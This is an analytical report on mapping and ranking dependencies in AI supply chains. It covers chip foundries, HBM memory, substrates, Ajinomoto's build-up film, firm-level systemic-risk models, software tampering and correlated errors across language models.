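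A map works better if it gives every legal entity its own entry and records ownership as a separate, dated link. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that belongs to one legal entity, makes this easier. Anyone can use it to look up the entity's registered name, address and national registration number, and the public record often also names the parent that consolidates the entity's accounts. Databases that use LEIs can be joined without guessing which companies match from the spelling of their names.

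Financial regulators introduced the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) after the 2008 crisis to identify the parties to financial trades. A small data-labelling firm or the volunteers behind a software library may have no reason to get one. The LEI does not identify factories, so it cannot show where something was made. Its parent field lists companies that consolidate the entity in their accounts, so a minority stake, even one as large as Meta's 49% of Scale AI, may not appear.

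### Why buyers lose sight of the chain

*Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) points out that a firm can observe only its direct suppliers and customers, which makes the tiers beyond them very hard to reconstruct.

Many companies that buy chips do not know where all of them were made. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a survey on mature-node chips, the older types used in cars, medical devices and many other products. Its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* (BIS 2024), released on 6 December, covers 97 companies that put chips into their products and together have nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue. Some 44% could not determine whether their products contained any chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China. Another 38% knew that some did, and 17% knew that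 none did. A company can answer that question without knowing where all its chips come from, so even fewer companies must have that full knowledge.

The companies' explanations mostly concern how chips are made, sold and documented, not carelessness. The firm that designs a chip often pays another to make it, and the finished chip may have no visible mark of its maker. Many buyers get their chips from distributors or inside finished electronics. Some suppliers refuse to share component details, which they regard as proprietary, and one respondent admitted that its own systems lacked the data fields to track a chip's origin. For defence products with known or expected Chinese chips, respondents could name the foundry in only 23% of cases. Legal powers to demand this information are of limited use when the company asked does not have it.

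BIS's figures also show why the record needs several fields. Products that contained or probably contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry made up 66% of sales. Including chips that foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung make in China raised this to 84%, so the share depends on whether foundries are classified by owner or location. Yet Chinese-owned foundries made only 2.8% of all the chips by number and 1.3% by value. A list of suppliers also wouldn't show whether a chip could be made elsewhere. Among 22 chip suppliers BIS surveyed, no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips they ordered from Chinese-owned foundries, while they already used another foundry for a further 41%.

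The survey's estimates of Chinese content are less certain than its finding about companies' ignorance of their supply chains. Three large companies accounted for 80% of the Chinese-made chips in the survey. Respondents who knew little about their supply chains gave much the same estimates as those who knew a lot. BIS takes this as a sign of consistency, but it may also mean that companies make similar guesses.

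### What industry totals hide

Company records are hard to get, so a mapmaker might settle for industry totals. Statistical offices already publish input-output tables, which show how much each industry sells to every other. In *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2024) tested how much predictive accuracy is lost by using such totals.

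They explain the problem with a small example. Two firms belong to the same industry, but one sells only to industry A and the other only to industry B. If a supplier of the first firm fails, A loses 25% of its output and B loses nothing. If a supplier of the second fails, A loses nothing and B loses 33%. The two failures look identical in an input-output table, so the model predicts the same losses each time, 12.5% for A and 16.7% for B.

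Diem and colleagues then built two models of the Hungarian economy in 2019, one with 243,399 firms and 1.1 million supply links, the other with the same data combined into 86 industries. They applied a shock to both, based on the jobs each firm cut between January and May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The firm-level model lost 11.5% of output and the industry-level model 9.6%. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 artificial shocks that hit each industry as hard as the original shock but affected different firms within it. Losses in the firm-level model ranged from 10.5% to 15.3%, while the industry-level model gave 9.6% every time, up to 37% below the firm-level result. The industry-level model's largest underestimate for a single industry, 59.5%, was for makers of computers, electronics and optical products, the category that includes chips. It overestimated losses for some other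 industries, in one case by 150%.

The firm-level and industry-level estimates still differ even if firms can find other suppliers. When Diem and colleagues reran the simulation with inputs that firms could fully substitute for one another, the firm-level losses fell to between 9.5% and 10.8%, and the industry-level estimate fell to 5.5%.

These comparisons are between models, so they do not prove that the firm-level model predicts real losses well. In their preprint, Diem and colleagues also call the lack of data on imports and exports a potentially strong limitation, and it would be a severe one for AI hardware, which crosses borders at almost every step. But whatever the exact percentages, knowing that the chip industry supplies the cloud industry is not enough to tell whether a fire at one plant will stop one data centre.

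### A proposal to map everything

Pichler and colleagues, writing in *Science*, want governments to build a firm-level network for the whole world economy, which they estimate would cover more than 300 million firms and 13 billion supply links. They would start with VAT records, which in some countries are detailed enough to show nearly every domestic trade between companies. Researchers have already used such records to map Hungary, Belgium, Chile, Kenya and several other countries.

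Under the plan, each country would first record its domestic trades, for instance through electronic invoices. The EU would then link its members' networks using the data it already collects on trade in goods between them, extended to services. The linked network would cover nearly 20% of world GDP, and customs data would add EU firms' trading partners outside the EU. Other blocs would do the same, and international bodies such as the OECD would set common standards. An alliance of governments, statistical offices, central banks, companies and scientists would run the system, with strict controls on access because the data could be used as a weapon.

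For AI, the proposal's European stage could capture ASML's purchases of optical parts from Zeiss, and the customs stage could capture ASML's sales to TSMC. Trade between SK hynix and Nvidia would have to come later, because neither company is European and the United States has no VAT. Pichler and colleagues accept that countries on bad terms will not share such data in the foreseeable future, which would clearly apply to China and the United States. They suggest filling the gaps with commercial databases and statistical estimates. Tax records also supply only part of the information needed for each entry in the map. They give the parties, the value and the date, but the Hungarian data had so little detail on products that Diem and colleagues had to assume each firm makes only one. A researcher behind the proposal, quoted by his institute, the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, said the joined-up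 European network was far from being realised.

### Where the entries could come from

A mapmaker would have to combine sources, which usually have different gaps. For instance, a customs record might list the importer but not the factory, while a building permit lists the factory but not its customers.

| Source | Fields it can help to fill | Typical error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Subsidiaries, large customers' share of sales, total inventories | Withheld customer names, all products added together | About 11 weeks after the year's end for SK hynix's 2025 report |
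| News and analysts' reports | Parties, item, dates, market shares | Inferences repeated as facts | Days |
| Commercial databases | Parties, sometimes value | Too many large listed firms, unclear methods | Varies with the sources behind them |
| VAT records | Domestic parties, value, dates | No foreign links, small trades below the reporting threshold | Monthly reports in Hungary, but years until researchers publish |
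| Customs records | Parties, type of goods, value, country of origin | Forwarding agents in place of the real buyer, broad product codes, no cloud services | Short for the authority; the public may never get them |
| Building permits | Site, developer, planned size | Changed plans, or a shell company as applicant | None: they usually come before construction |
| Satellite images | Site, progress of construction | No view of the equipment inside or of the customers | Days to weeks |
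| Supplier declarations and surveys | Place, substitutes, switching time, stock | Refusals, and suppliers who do not know | Eleven months from BIS's survey to its report |

Only the last row covers switching time and the stock of a particular item. Companies have to supply these two fields, but a patient mapmaker can estimate the others from outside.

### The smallest dataset for each use

Few users need all ten fields, and a map with a single purpose can have far fewer. Every map needs the identity of the parties, the item, a date and a source.

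A map used to warn people about a compromised component has to identify the exact version and list everyone who received it. It does not need to record quantities, because one copy of a tampered library is enough to do harm. For software and models, lists of components can hold most of this information.

A court or regulator that wants to assign responsibility needs to know which legal entity supplied the item and on what dates, with evidence good enough to survive a challenge. The place of production may also matter because it can decide whose law applies, but information about stocks and substitutes is irrelevant for this purpose.

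Competition authorities need to know every supplier's share of a well-defined market and who owns whom. They do not need to know about individual plants, and they do not need customers' names to measure concentration.

Preparing for shortages requires the most data. A planner needs to know which plant supplies the buyer, what share of the buyer's supply comes from it, which substitutes have spare capacity, how long switching would take, and how much stock there is. Most of this is missing or only estimated in the public record for SK hynix and Nvidia, even though theirs is one of the AI supply links that journalists and analysts cover most closely.

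## How can we tell which dependencies matter most?

An outage at a cloud provider and a tampered software library can both harm the people who use a chatbot, but a precaution against one is rarely much use against the other. It makes sense, then, to sort dependencies by the kind of harm they can do before ranking them. There are four kinds:

- Supply stops, perhaps because of a fire, a bankruptcy or a war.
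- The item arrives on time, but it is faulty or somebody has tampered with it.
- The supplier, or a government with power over it, uses the dependency as leverage by cutting off supply or threatening to.
- Many users fail together because they share a component.

Stoppages and leverage mainly threaten availability. If the doctor's chatbot goes offline, the doctor has to write the summary by hand. Tampering and shared failure also threaten safety, because the chatbot keeps running and the doctor may trust a wrong summary. The distinction isn't strict, since an outage can hurt patients in a hospital that has come to rely on the chatbot. But it matters for ranking dependencies, because the best-developed measures deal with lost supply.

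### The cost of a stoppage

Suppose a supplier provides a share *q* of some input and needs *T* months to recover from a failure, and the buyer's stock can stand in for that supplier's deliveries for *s* months. The buyer then loses

*q* × max(0, *T* − *s*)

months of normal output. This is the length of the shortage, as in the earlier example of memory stacks, multiplied by the share of supply that is missing.

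Suppose a chip company gets 60% of its packaging from a supplier that would need 12 months to recover from a failure, and the company holds one month of stock. If that supplier failed, the company would lose 0.6 × (12 − 1) = 6.6 months of output. The company also gets 90% of its connectors from a supplier that could recover in half a month, and it holds two months of stock. It would lose no output if that supplier failed, but a ranking by market share would put the connectors first.

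The calculated loss depends on the unit used to measure stock. If the company had enough packaging for one month of its entire production, that stock would replace the failed supplier's 60% for 1.67 months, and the loss would be 6.2 months.

The formula assumes that no other supplier can step in, that output falls in proportion to the missing input, and that the failed supplier delivers nothing until it has fully recovered. If other suppliers have spare capacity, the true loss is smaller. The loss may be less than proportional if a company saves its remaining packaging for its most profitable chips, or more than proportional if a data centre cannot open because it lacks one kind of part.

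When assessing leverage, *T* should be the time needed to build a substitute, because a government may never lift an export ban, whereas owners usually repair a burnt factory. Whoever imposes the ban can also wait until stocks are low. Leverage also depends on how much the supplier would lose by cutting off supply. Akimitsu traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country can turn uneven trade dependence into political power. SK hynix would put about 15% of its revenue at risk by cutting off its largest customer. A country that stops exporting gallium probably loses far less, because buyers spend so little on it.

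### Stress tests at Ford

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) applied a fuller version of this calculation to Ford, which had up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials. When floods in Thailand disrupted one of its second-tier suppliers in 2011, Ford had to halt worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

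Their model removes one supplier site at a time for its *time to recover*, the time it needs to return to full operation. An optimisation program then finds Ford's best response, which may involve moving stock, redirecting supplies or idling plants. The site's impact is what Ford still loses in vehicles, sales or profit. Ford can therefore learn where a flood or fire would matter before estimating how likely one is, which is the hardest part of the usual risk analysis.

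Suppliers may be too optimistic about their recovery times. The model therefore also calculates a *time to survive*, the longest that Ford could continue without any loss after a site stops. If this is ten weeks and the supplier promises to recover in two, the supplier could be eight weeks late without causing Ford a loss. If it is three days, Ford has to question the supplier closely. Many of Ford's suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week.

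In Simchi-Levi and colleagues' model of Ford's supply chain, 2,773 of 4,534 sites would cause no loss if they failed, and 408 would cause a very high loss. A site's impact did not correlate with how much Ford spent there. The model flagged a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had paid little attention to, while Ford had been monitoring more than 400 sites that posed no significant risk. The published data are masked, and Ford funded the work and employed five of the nine authors, so the general pattern deserves more trust than the exact counts.

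### How a failure spreads through an economy

Ford's model shows the losses to one company, but a government also needs to know how much the rest of the economy would lose. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI), which is the share of the whole network's output that would disappear if a firm failed and nobody replaced its sales or purchases.

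The calculation starts from VAT records of who sells to whom. A simulation removes one firm, and its customers then produce what they can with their remaining inputs and pass the shortage on to their own customers. Meanwhile the failed firm's suppliers lose sales and cut their own orders. The simulation repeats these steps until the changes become negligible. The index is then

ESRI = Σ *w*ᵢ (1 − *h*ᵢ)

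where *w*ᵢ is firm *i*'s share of all sales in the network and *h*ᵢ is the fraction of its original output that it can still produce and sell.

The result depends heavily on which inputs a firm cannot do without. In one of Diem and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer has two essential suppliers and one non-essential supplier. If an essential supplier fails, the manufacturer and a customer that needs its product both stop completely. If the non-essential supplier fails, both keep two thirds of their output.

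The effect of a failure also depends on how easily customers can replace the supplier, which the model estimates from market shares. A supplier with a small market share passes on only part of the shock, because its customers can go elsewhere. A follow-up study, *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses* (2023), explains that firms with almost 100% of their market count as virtually irreplaceable and pass on the full shock. It also describes a distortion in Hungary's electricity market, which a few owners dominate through many smaller companies. Each company has a low market share, so the index makes it look easier to replace than it is.

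The network for Hungary in 2017 contained 91,595 firms. Only 165 had an ESRI above 1%, but 32 of those had an ESRI of about 23% each. These 32 firms differed in size by a factor of up to about 10,000. Roughly two thirds of them depended on one another so closely that if one failed, the rest of that group failed too. The others were mostly small firms that supplied the group with something essential.

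The group of 32 disappeared when Diem and colleagues treated every input as non-essential, and grew to 743 firms at about 30% each when they kept essential inputs but ignored replaceability. Irreplaceable inputs therefore produce the extreme values, and misjudging which inputs are irreplaceable can change the ranking completely. The ranking is also unstable over time, as 12 of the 32 highest-ranked firms in 2016 had left the top group a year later.

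Applying the index to AI would require better data on inputs. Diem and colleagues use industry codes to decide which inputs are essential. In their main scenario, factories can do without services in the short term, and service companies have no essential inputs. In the simulation, a model developer that lost its only cloud provider would therefore keep some of its output, which is plainly wrong. Their data also leave out imports and exports.

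The study's policy advice is easier to apply elsewhere than its numbers. In the 2021 preprint, Diem and colleagues suggest that the riskiest firms hold larger stocks and have at least one back-up supplier for every critical product they buy. They also want countries to show firms the dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. A small supplier to the core can become much less risky if its customer finds a second source, even if the supplier changes nothing.

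### Why a free library can matter more than a factory

None of these measures would pick out numpy, the free Python library that many AI programs depend on. Nobody pays for it, so it doesn't appear in VAT records and its ESRI is zero. The loss formula also gives zero, because if numpy's maintainers stopped work, existing copies would keep running and users would have a long time to find an alternative. The danger is that someone tampers with a new version and the maintainers release it as usual.

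Three criteria fit this danger better. Reach is the number of systems that contain the component, directly or through other components. Privilege is what the component can do where it runs. A program that manages a training cluster may be able to copy or alter a model's weights, while a charting tool on an isolated laptop can do little. Detectability is how easily somebody would notice the tampering. An altered dataset may go unnoticed until the model gives strange answers months after training, whereas a buyer notices a missing shipment on the day it is due.

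Cen and colleagues support the case for reach by pointing out that an upstream organisation's behaviour affects everyone who builds directly or indirectly on what it provides. The small suppliers in Diem and colleagues' work are also important because of whom they supply, although that finding concerns lost supply. The case for privilege and ease of detection rests on reasoning rather than data. An attacker with greater access can do more, and the damage can grow for as long as nobody notices.

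A mapmaker could grade each component as low, medium or high on each of the three criteria and start with those that are widely used, highly privileged and hard to check. A component with few users but access to a leading model's weights would also be worth examining, because an attacker might need to copy those weights only once. Combining the grades in a formula would be premature, because there is no evidence of how much reach should offset a lack of privilege.

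### When everyone makes the same mistake

Shared failure can happen without a stoppage or an attack. Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm an *algorithmic monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced.

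In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. An independent evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion, and when two evaluators disagree about the best candidate, both of their picks are often good. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Adopting the algorithm makes a firm more likely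 to hire the best candidate, but the firm ignores the harm to its rival.

The theorem does not mean that shared algorithms usually do harm. If the algorithm were almost perfect, it would lead the firms to the two best candidates, and the loss would vanish. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether the same holds in other models. Many AI users also don't compete for the same thing. Two hospitals that use the same chatbot, for example, do not take patients from each other by doing so, but they may make the same error on the same day.

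Organizations that buy different models may still get the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common.

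A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Tests like this could help mapmakers find undocumented links, but mapmakers would still need other evidence to confirm a link, since two models may agree for other reasons.

Shared errors also make faults harder to detect. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges favour models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become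 more capable.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can still underestimate the risk. For example, three models might each answer four questions. In one case, a different model misses each of the first three questions, and all three models miss the fourth. In another, a different pair misses each of the first three questions, and no model misses the fourth. In both cases, every model misses two questions and every pair misses one together. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

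*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could have inflated it. Still, where every model was wrong, no vote among them could have produced the correct answer.

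Other evidence is less alarming because it shows that good models do not always fail alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far several models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini deviated least, and their deviations had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. This result covers only one pair of good models on one set of tasks.

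*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that there is no neutral measure of excessive agreement, because the result depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models and on which models and questions one compares. Kim and colleagues use random guessing as their baseline, which makes excessive agreement easy to find because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It estimates how often two wrong answers to the same question would match, based on models other than those being compared.

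The models in these studies clearly share more errors than random guessing would produce, but it is uncertain how much of this comes from shared suppliers. Shared training data and the difficulty of the questions could each explain part of it. A hospital that wants a back-up chatbot should therefore test both the main chatbot and the back-up on its own cases. A supply-chain map can show that two chatbots use the same base model, but it cannot establish that different base models will fail independently.

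### Important to the economy, or to safety?

Even with perfect data, people would rank dependencies differently because they worry about different outcomes. Akimitsu treats concentrated inputs as a strategic weakness of the AI economy, while Diem and colleagues measure lost output. Gambacorta and Shreeti consider effects on consumer choice, innovation, operational resilience, cyber security and financial stability. On any of these views, a long interruption in the supply of AI chips would be among the worst possible disruptions.

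Someone concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, would instead ask which dependencies determine who can build or obtain systems with these capabilities. A shortage of chips might slow the development of those systems. Akimitsu cites an argument by Sastry and colleagues (2024) that computing power is uniquely governable because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because few companies produce it. If so, the concentration that an economist would see as a weakness also gives governments a means of control. A second source of advanced chips would make shortages less likely but give governments another supplier to supervise.

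Ranking dependencies by their effect on oversight would produce yet another list. Suppose a developer uses one model to check the safety of another, and both were trained on the same flawed dataset. The dataset would rank low economically, since it may have been free and both models would keep working if it were withdrawn now. It would still rank near the top for anyone who relies on the check, because the checking model may miss faults that it shares with the other model.

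More data will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what to protect. A single score would require deciding how many months of lost chip production are as bad as an undetected flaw, and the mapmaker has no special authority to decide that. It would be better to publish a separate ranking for each kind of harm, with the figures and assumptions behind it. Gallium would then rank near the top for leverage, and numpy near the top for tampering.

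## Which chip-making dependencies matter?

An AI accelerator starts as a design file and ends as a package of silicon, memory and copper roughly nine centimetres across. Some suppliers in this process provide tools, which keep working for a while if the supplier stops deliveries. Others provide parts or materials that go into every chip, and their customers have to stop production when the stock runs out.

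### From the design file to the package

Nvidia, AMD and Google design their chips with specialised software from a few suppliers. If one of those suppliers withdrew its licences, foundries could keep making chips from finished designs, but the loss would affect the next generation of chips.

A foundry that received no more lithography machines from ASML would likewise keep the ones it had, although it would need spare parts and servicing. An interruption would therefore delay new factories well before it cut current output. American and German companies in turn control components essential to ASML, as Europa Press notes in its report on Liu and Turobov's study.

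The foundry step is harder to do without. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, largely because of the clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip.

Memory makers face the same delay. More than 20 significant companies made memory in the 1990s, but repeated cycles of shortage and overbuilding bankrupted most of them, leaving Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory space. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a company that makes more HBM has to give up a much larger amount of memory for phones and laptops.

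TSMC also does most advanced packaging. The package then needs a substrate, a dense board that connects it to the much coarser wiring of a server's circuit board. Unimicron, Ibiden and Shinko have about three quarters of the market by most estimates, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026*. Older figures imply a smaller share. Yamamoto (2022), in the Japanese business magazine Diamond, ranks Ibiden first with 28% of all package substrates in 2020 and Shinko second with 17%. On those figures, Unimicron had at most 17%, and the three together had at most 62%. Either the market has become more concentrated or the newer estimates cover only high-end substrates.

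Gases and chemicals are the least documented part of the chip-making supply chain. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, puts world sales of chip materials at $73.2 billion in 2025, including $45.8 billion for materials used to make wafers into chips. These totals do not show how many companies could supply a given foundry with helium or a particular acid. More is known about a few inputs. Five firms make 90% of silicon wafers. China has a near-monopoly on gallium, but this dependency is unusually easy to remedy because alumina refineries elsewhere could add equipment to extract the metal. Akimitsu cites an estimate that waste streams from alumina refining could yield five times current production.

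| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | What is not public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | Unclear; no factory needed | Which licences each design depends on | Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | Unclear | Each customer's place in the queue | Akimitsu |
| Advanced foundry work | TSMC, about 90% | Two to four years, sometimes longer | Wafers for each customer | CNAS |
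| HBM | Three firms, the largest with about 57% | Several years | Stacks for each customer, and the plant they come from | Akimitsu, CNAS |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Unclear; supply eased between 2023 and 2026 | Capacity reserved for each customer | Akimitsu, CNAS |
| Substrates | Three firms, about 75% | Unclear | Spare capacity and stocks of film | Tom's Hardware |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% | Unclear | Stocks held by each foundry | Akimitsu |
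| Gases and chemicals | Varies; China makes 99% of gallium | Varies | Supplier shares for most of them | Akimitsu |

### The step that limits output

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one sets the total. If suppliers can deliver *K*ᵢ units of part *i* in a year and each package uses *a*ᵢ of them, the number of packages cannot exceed

min (*K*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ)

across all parts. A package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and eight stacks of HBM. Suppose Nvidia could get 4 million dies, 12 million stacks and enough packaging for 1.8 million units. The dies would be enough for 2 million packages but the memory for only 1.5 million, so memory is the limit and extra packaging would add nothing. If memory output rose by half, packaging would become the limit, at 1.8 million.

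The actual limit has moved in much this way. Packaging held back production in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 the most common constraint was electricity for data centres. By May 2026, CNAS found that the tightest constraints were memory and logic wafers, which are cut into processor dies, with packaging "tight but easing". TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could make, and in April 2026 he did not expect supply to catch up until 2027. SK hynix's chief executive has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Song (2026) reported for the Korean news service Edaily that by late August the shortage was spreading to the insulating film inside substrates.

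The bottleneck also differs between companies, because each has its own contracts. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging, even though packaging was no longer the industry's worst problem. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. At OpenAI, Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the bottleneck was chips, while his chief operating officer named memory in March, and both may have been right.

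Public accounts showed that TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, despite a boom in AI spending. Since a factory takes two to four years to build, low investment in those years meant tight supply around 2026 if demand kept growing. The companies had reason to be cautious. After the pandemic, buyers had ordered the same chips from several suppliers to make sure of getting some, and manufacturers that built factories for those orders lost money. A map that recorded planned capacity alongside current capacity would have shown the coming slowdown in new capacity, although nobody could have been sure that demand would outgrow supply.

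### How anyone outside can tell

Prices are the best evidence of a shortage when they cover a single step in the supply chain. Some prices of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by more than 600% in 2025, which is hard to explain without a shortage of memory. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, is also higher than it was several years ago, although older hardware normally gets cheaper. This increase is harder to attribute to a shortage of chips, because the rental price also covers the data centre and its power, and would rise if buildings or electricity were scarce.

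Another sign is how fully factories are running. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose estimates CNAS uses, TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and has run them near or above 100% since late that year. It got above 100% partly by delaying maintenance. These lines make the processors for Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's recent accelerators. TSMC has also sold its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and it sold the capacity of its planned fourth Arizona factory before starting construction.

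Company statements are plentiful but need more care. A supplier that talks about scarcity may find it easier to raise prices, and the same demand can appear twice in an order book. TSMC's chief executive admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. CNAS also has an interest in emphasising scarcity, which strengthens its argument for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Its diagnosis is still convincing because prices, factory use and customers' behaviour all support it. Meta, for instance, decided to keep some old data centres running longer because it could not get new servers fast enough.

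None of these signs shows which customer will get less capacity than it needs. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, while it reserved some for Apple, whose orders have been reliable for years, at lower prices than others might have paid. An outsider who assumed that wafers go to the highest bidder would have predicted this allocation incorrectly.

### The film under the chip

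According to Liu and Turobov's study, the Japanese company Ajinomoto has over 95% of the market for Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), a material used in AI chips. ABF insulates the wiring inside the chips' substrates.

The connection points on a processor are micrometres apart, while the wires on a circuit board are hundreds of micrometres apart or more. A substrate connects the two through many layers of copper wiring, and the film keeps the layers from short-circuiting. The manufacturer presses a sheet of film onto a stiff core, makes tiny holes in it, usually with a laser, deposits copper on top, and then repeats the process with the next sheet. Each sheet is about 10 micrometres thick, according to the Brazilian business report *O tempero que sustenta a IA* (Exame, 2026). Manufacturers previously used an insulating ink, which took longer to apply and trapped air bubbles.

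Exame attributes the 95% figure to Ajinomoto itself. A market-research summary, *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)*, shows that the company claims over 95% of insulating films for high-performance chips and almost 100% in major PCs. Neither figure is a share of all build-up film. In 2022, Yamamoto also put Ajinomoto's share at about 95%, with about 5% for the Japanese firm Sekisui Chemical, and reported that Sekisui was expected to reach 20% to 30% after 2026. Tom's Hardware now puts Sekisui's share in the low single digits, so there is little sign of that growth.

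Production figures give a rough check on Ajinomoto's market share. Ajinomoto made about 2 million square metres of film a month in the second quarter of 2026, or 24 million a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. The same article reports that the Chinese firm Huazheng has a line that can make 3 million square metres a year and is reportedly running at full capacity. If both figures are right, Ajinomoto makes at most 24 million of every 27 million square metres, or 89%. A second Huazheng line, due at the end of 2026, would double Huazheng's capacity and lower that maximum to 80% if Ajinomoto's output stayed the same.

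But the article also puts China's self-sufficiency in the film below 5%. If Huazheng's 3 million square metres were less than 5% of Chinese demand, China would need over 60 million a year, more than twice Ajinomoto's output. Some of these numbers must be wrong, out of date or about different kinds of film. Ajinomoto's near-monopoly in film for leading AI processors is credible, because independent reports agree on who its few rivals are and how far behind they remain. No independent source confirms the exact 95% figure, and Ajinomoto's share of all build-up film could well be under 90%.

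### How much film does AI need?

The largest packages are growing, and they also need more layers. Ibiden's plans for its most advanced substrates go from 90 by 90 millimetres with ten layers of film on each side in 2026 to 130 by 130 millimetres with fourteen from 2030. Ignoring waste, the first takes

2 × 10 × 0.09² = 0.16 square metres of film

and the second 0.47, almost three times as much. Ajinomoto plans to raise its capacity by about half by 2030, and its third plant will not open until around 2032.

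Accelerators seem to use only a small part of Ajinomoto's film. Nvidia shipped an estimated 3.2 million Blackwell packages up to the end of 2025. Even if each had a substrate of Ibiden's 2026 size, they would have contained about 520,000 square metres of film, roughly a week's output. If manufacturers wasted three quarters of the film they used, the total would still be only about a month's output. Most of the rest presumably goes into server processors, network chips and PCs. Ajinomoto can therefore protect the supply for accelerators in a shortage by making other customers wait, and Song reports that it has decided to give AI priority. A long stoppage at its plants would be far worse, because there would be little film to share out and no large second supplier.

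Spending on the film is a poor measure of this danger. TrendForce reported that Ajinomoto's whole electronic materials business had sales of ¥100.7 billion (about $630 million) in its last financial year. That is under 1% of total sales of chip materials. But film makes up around 30% of the cost of a substrate's materials, so the 30% price rise that Ajinomoto announced in May 2026 adds about 9% to that cost. The film's price therefore matters more to a substrate maker than gallium's price does to a chipmaker.

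Tom's Hardware describes the price rise as confirmed and the 30% cut in deliveries to China as unconfirmed, because the cut was reported only by a Chinese outlet citing unnamed sources. A map that included both would have to mark the cut as less certain.

The dependence has been public for years. Fortune (2021) named Ajinomoto as the producer of the film in a report on substrate makers during the previous chip shortage, when a lack of substrates held back graphics processors. Buyers would have learned more from a comparison of planned film capacity with planned package sizes. Much of the data for this is available because Ajinomoto and Ibiden publish their plans. The comparison would also need the number of packages each chip designer expects to sell, which is much harder to get.

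### Who is the chip for?

A supplier may know its direct customer well but not know who will use the product. Ajinomoto sells its film to substrate makers rather than chipmakers, although it works with chipmakers on new versions. A foundry may not know the end user either, because the company that sends it a design and an order may be buying for someone else, and the finished dies may go through a packaging firm and a distributor before anyone installs them.

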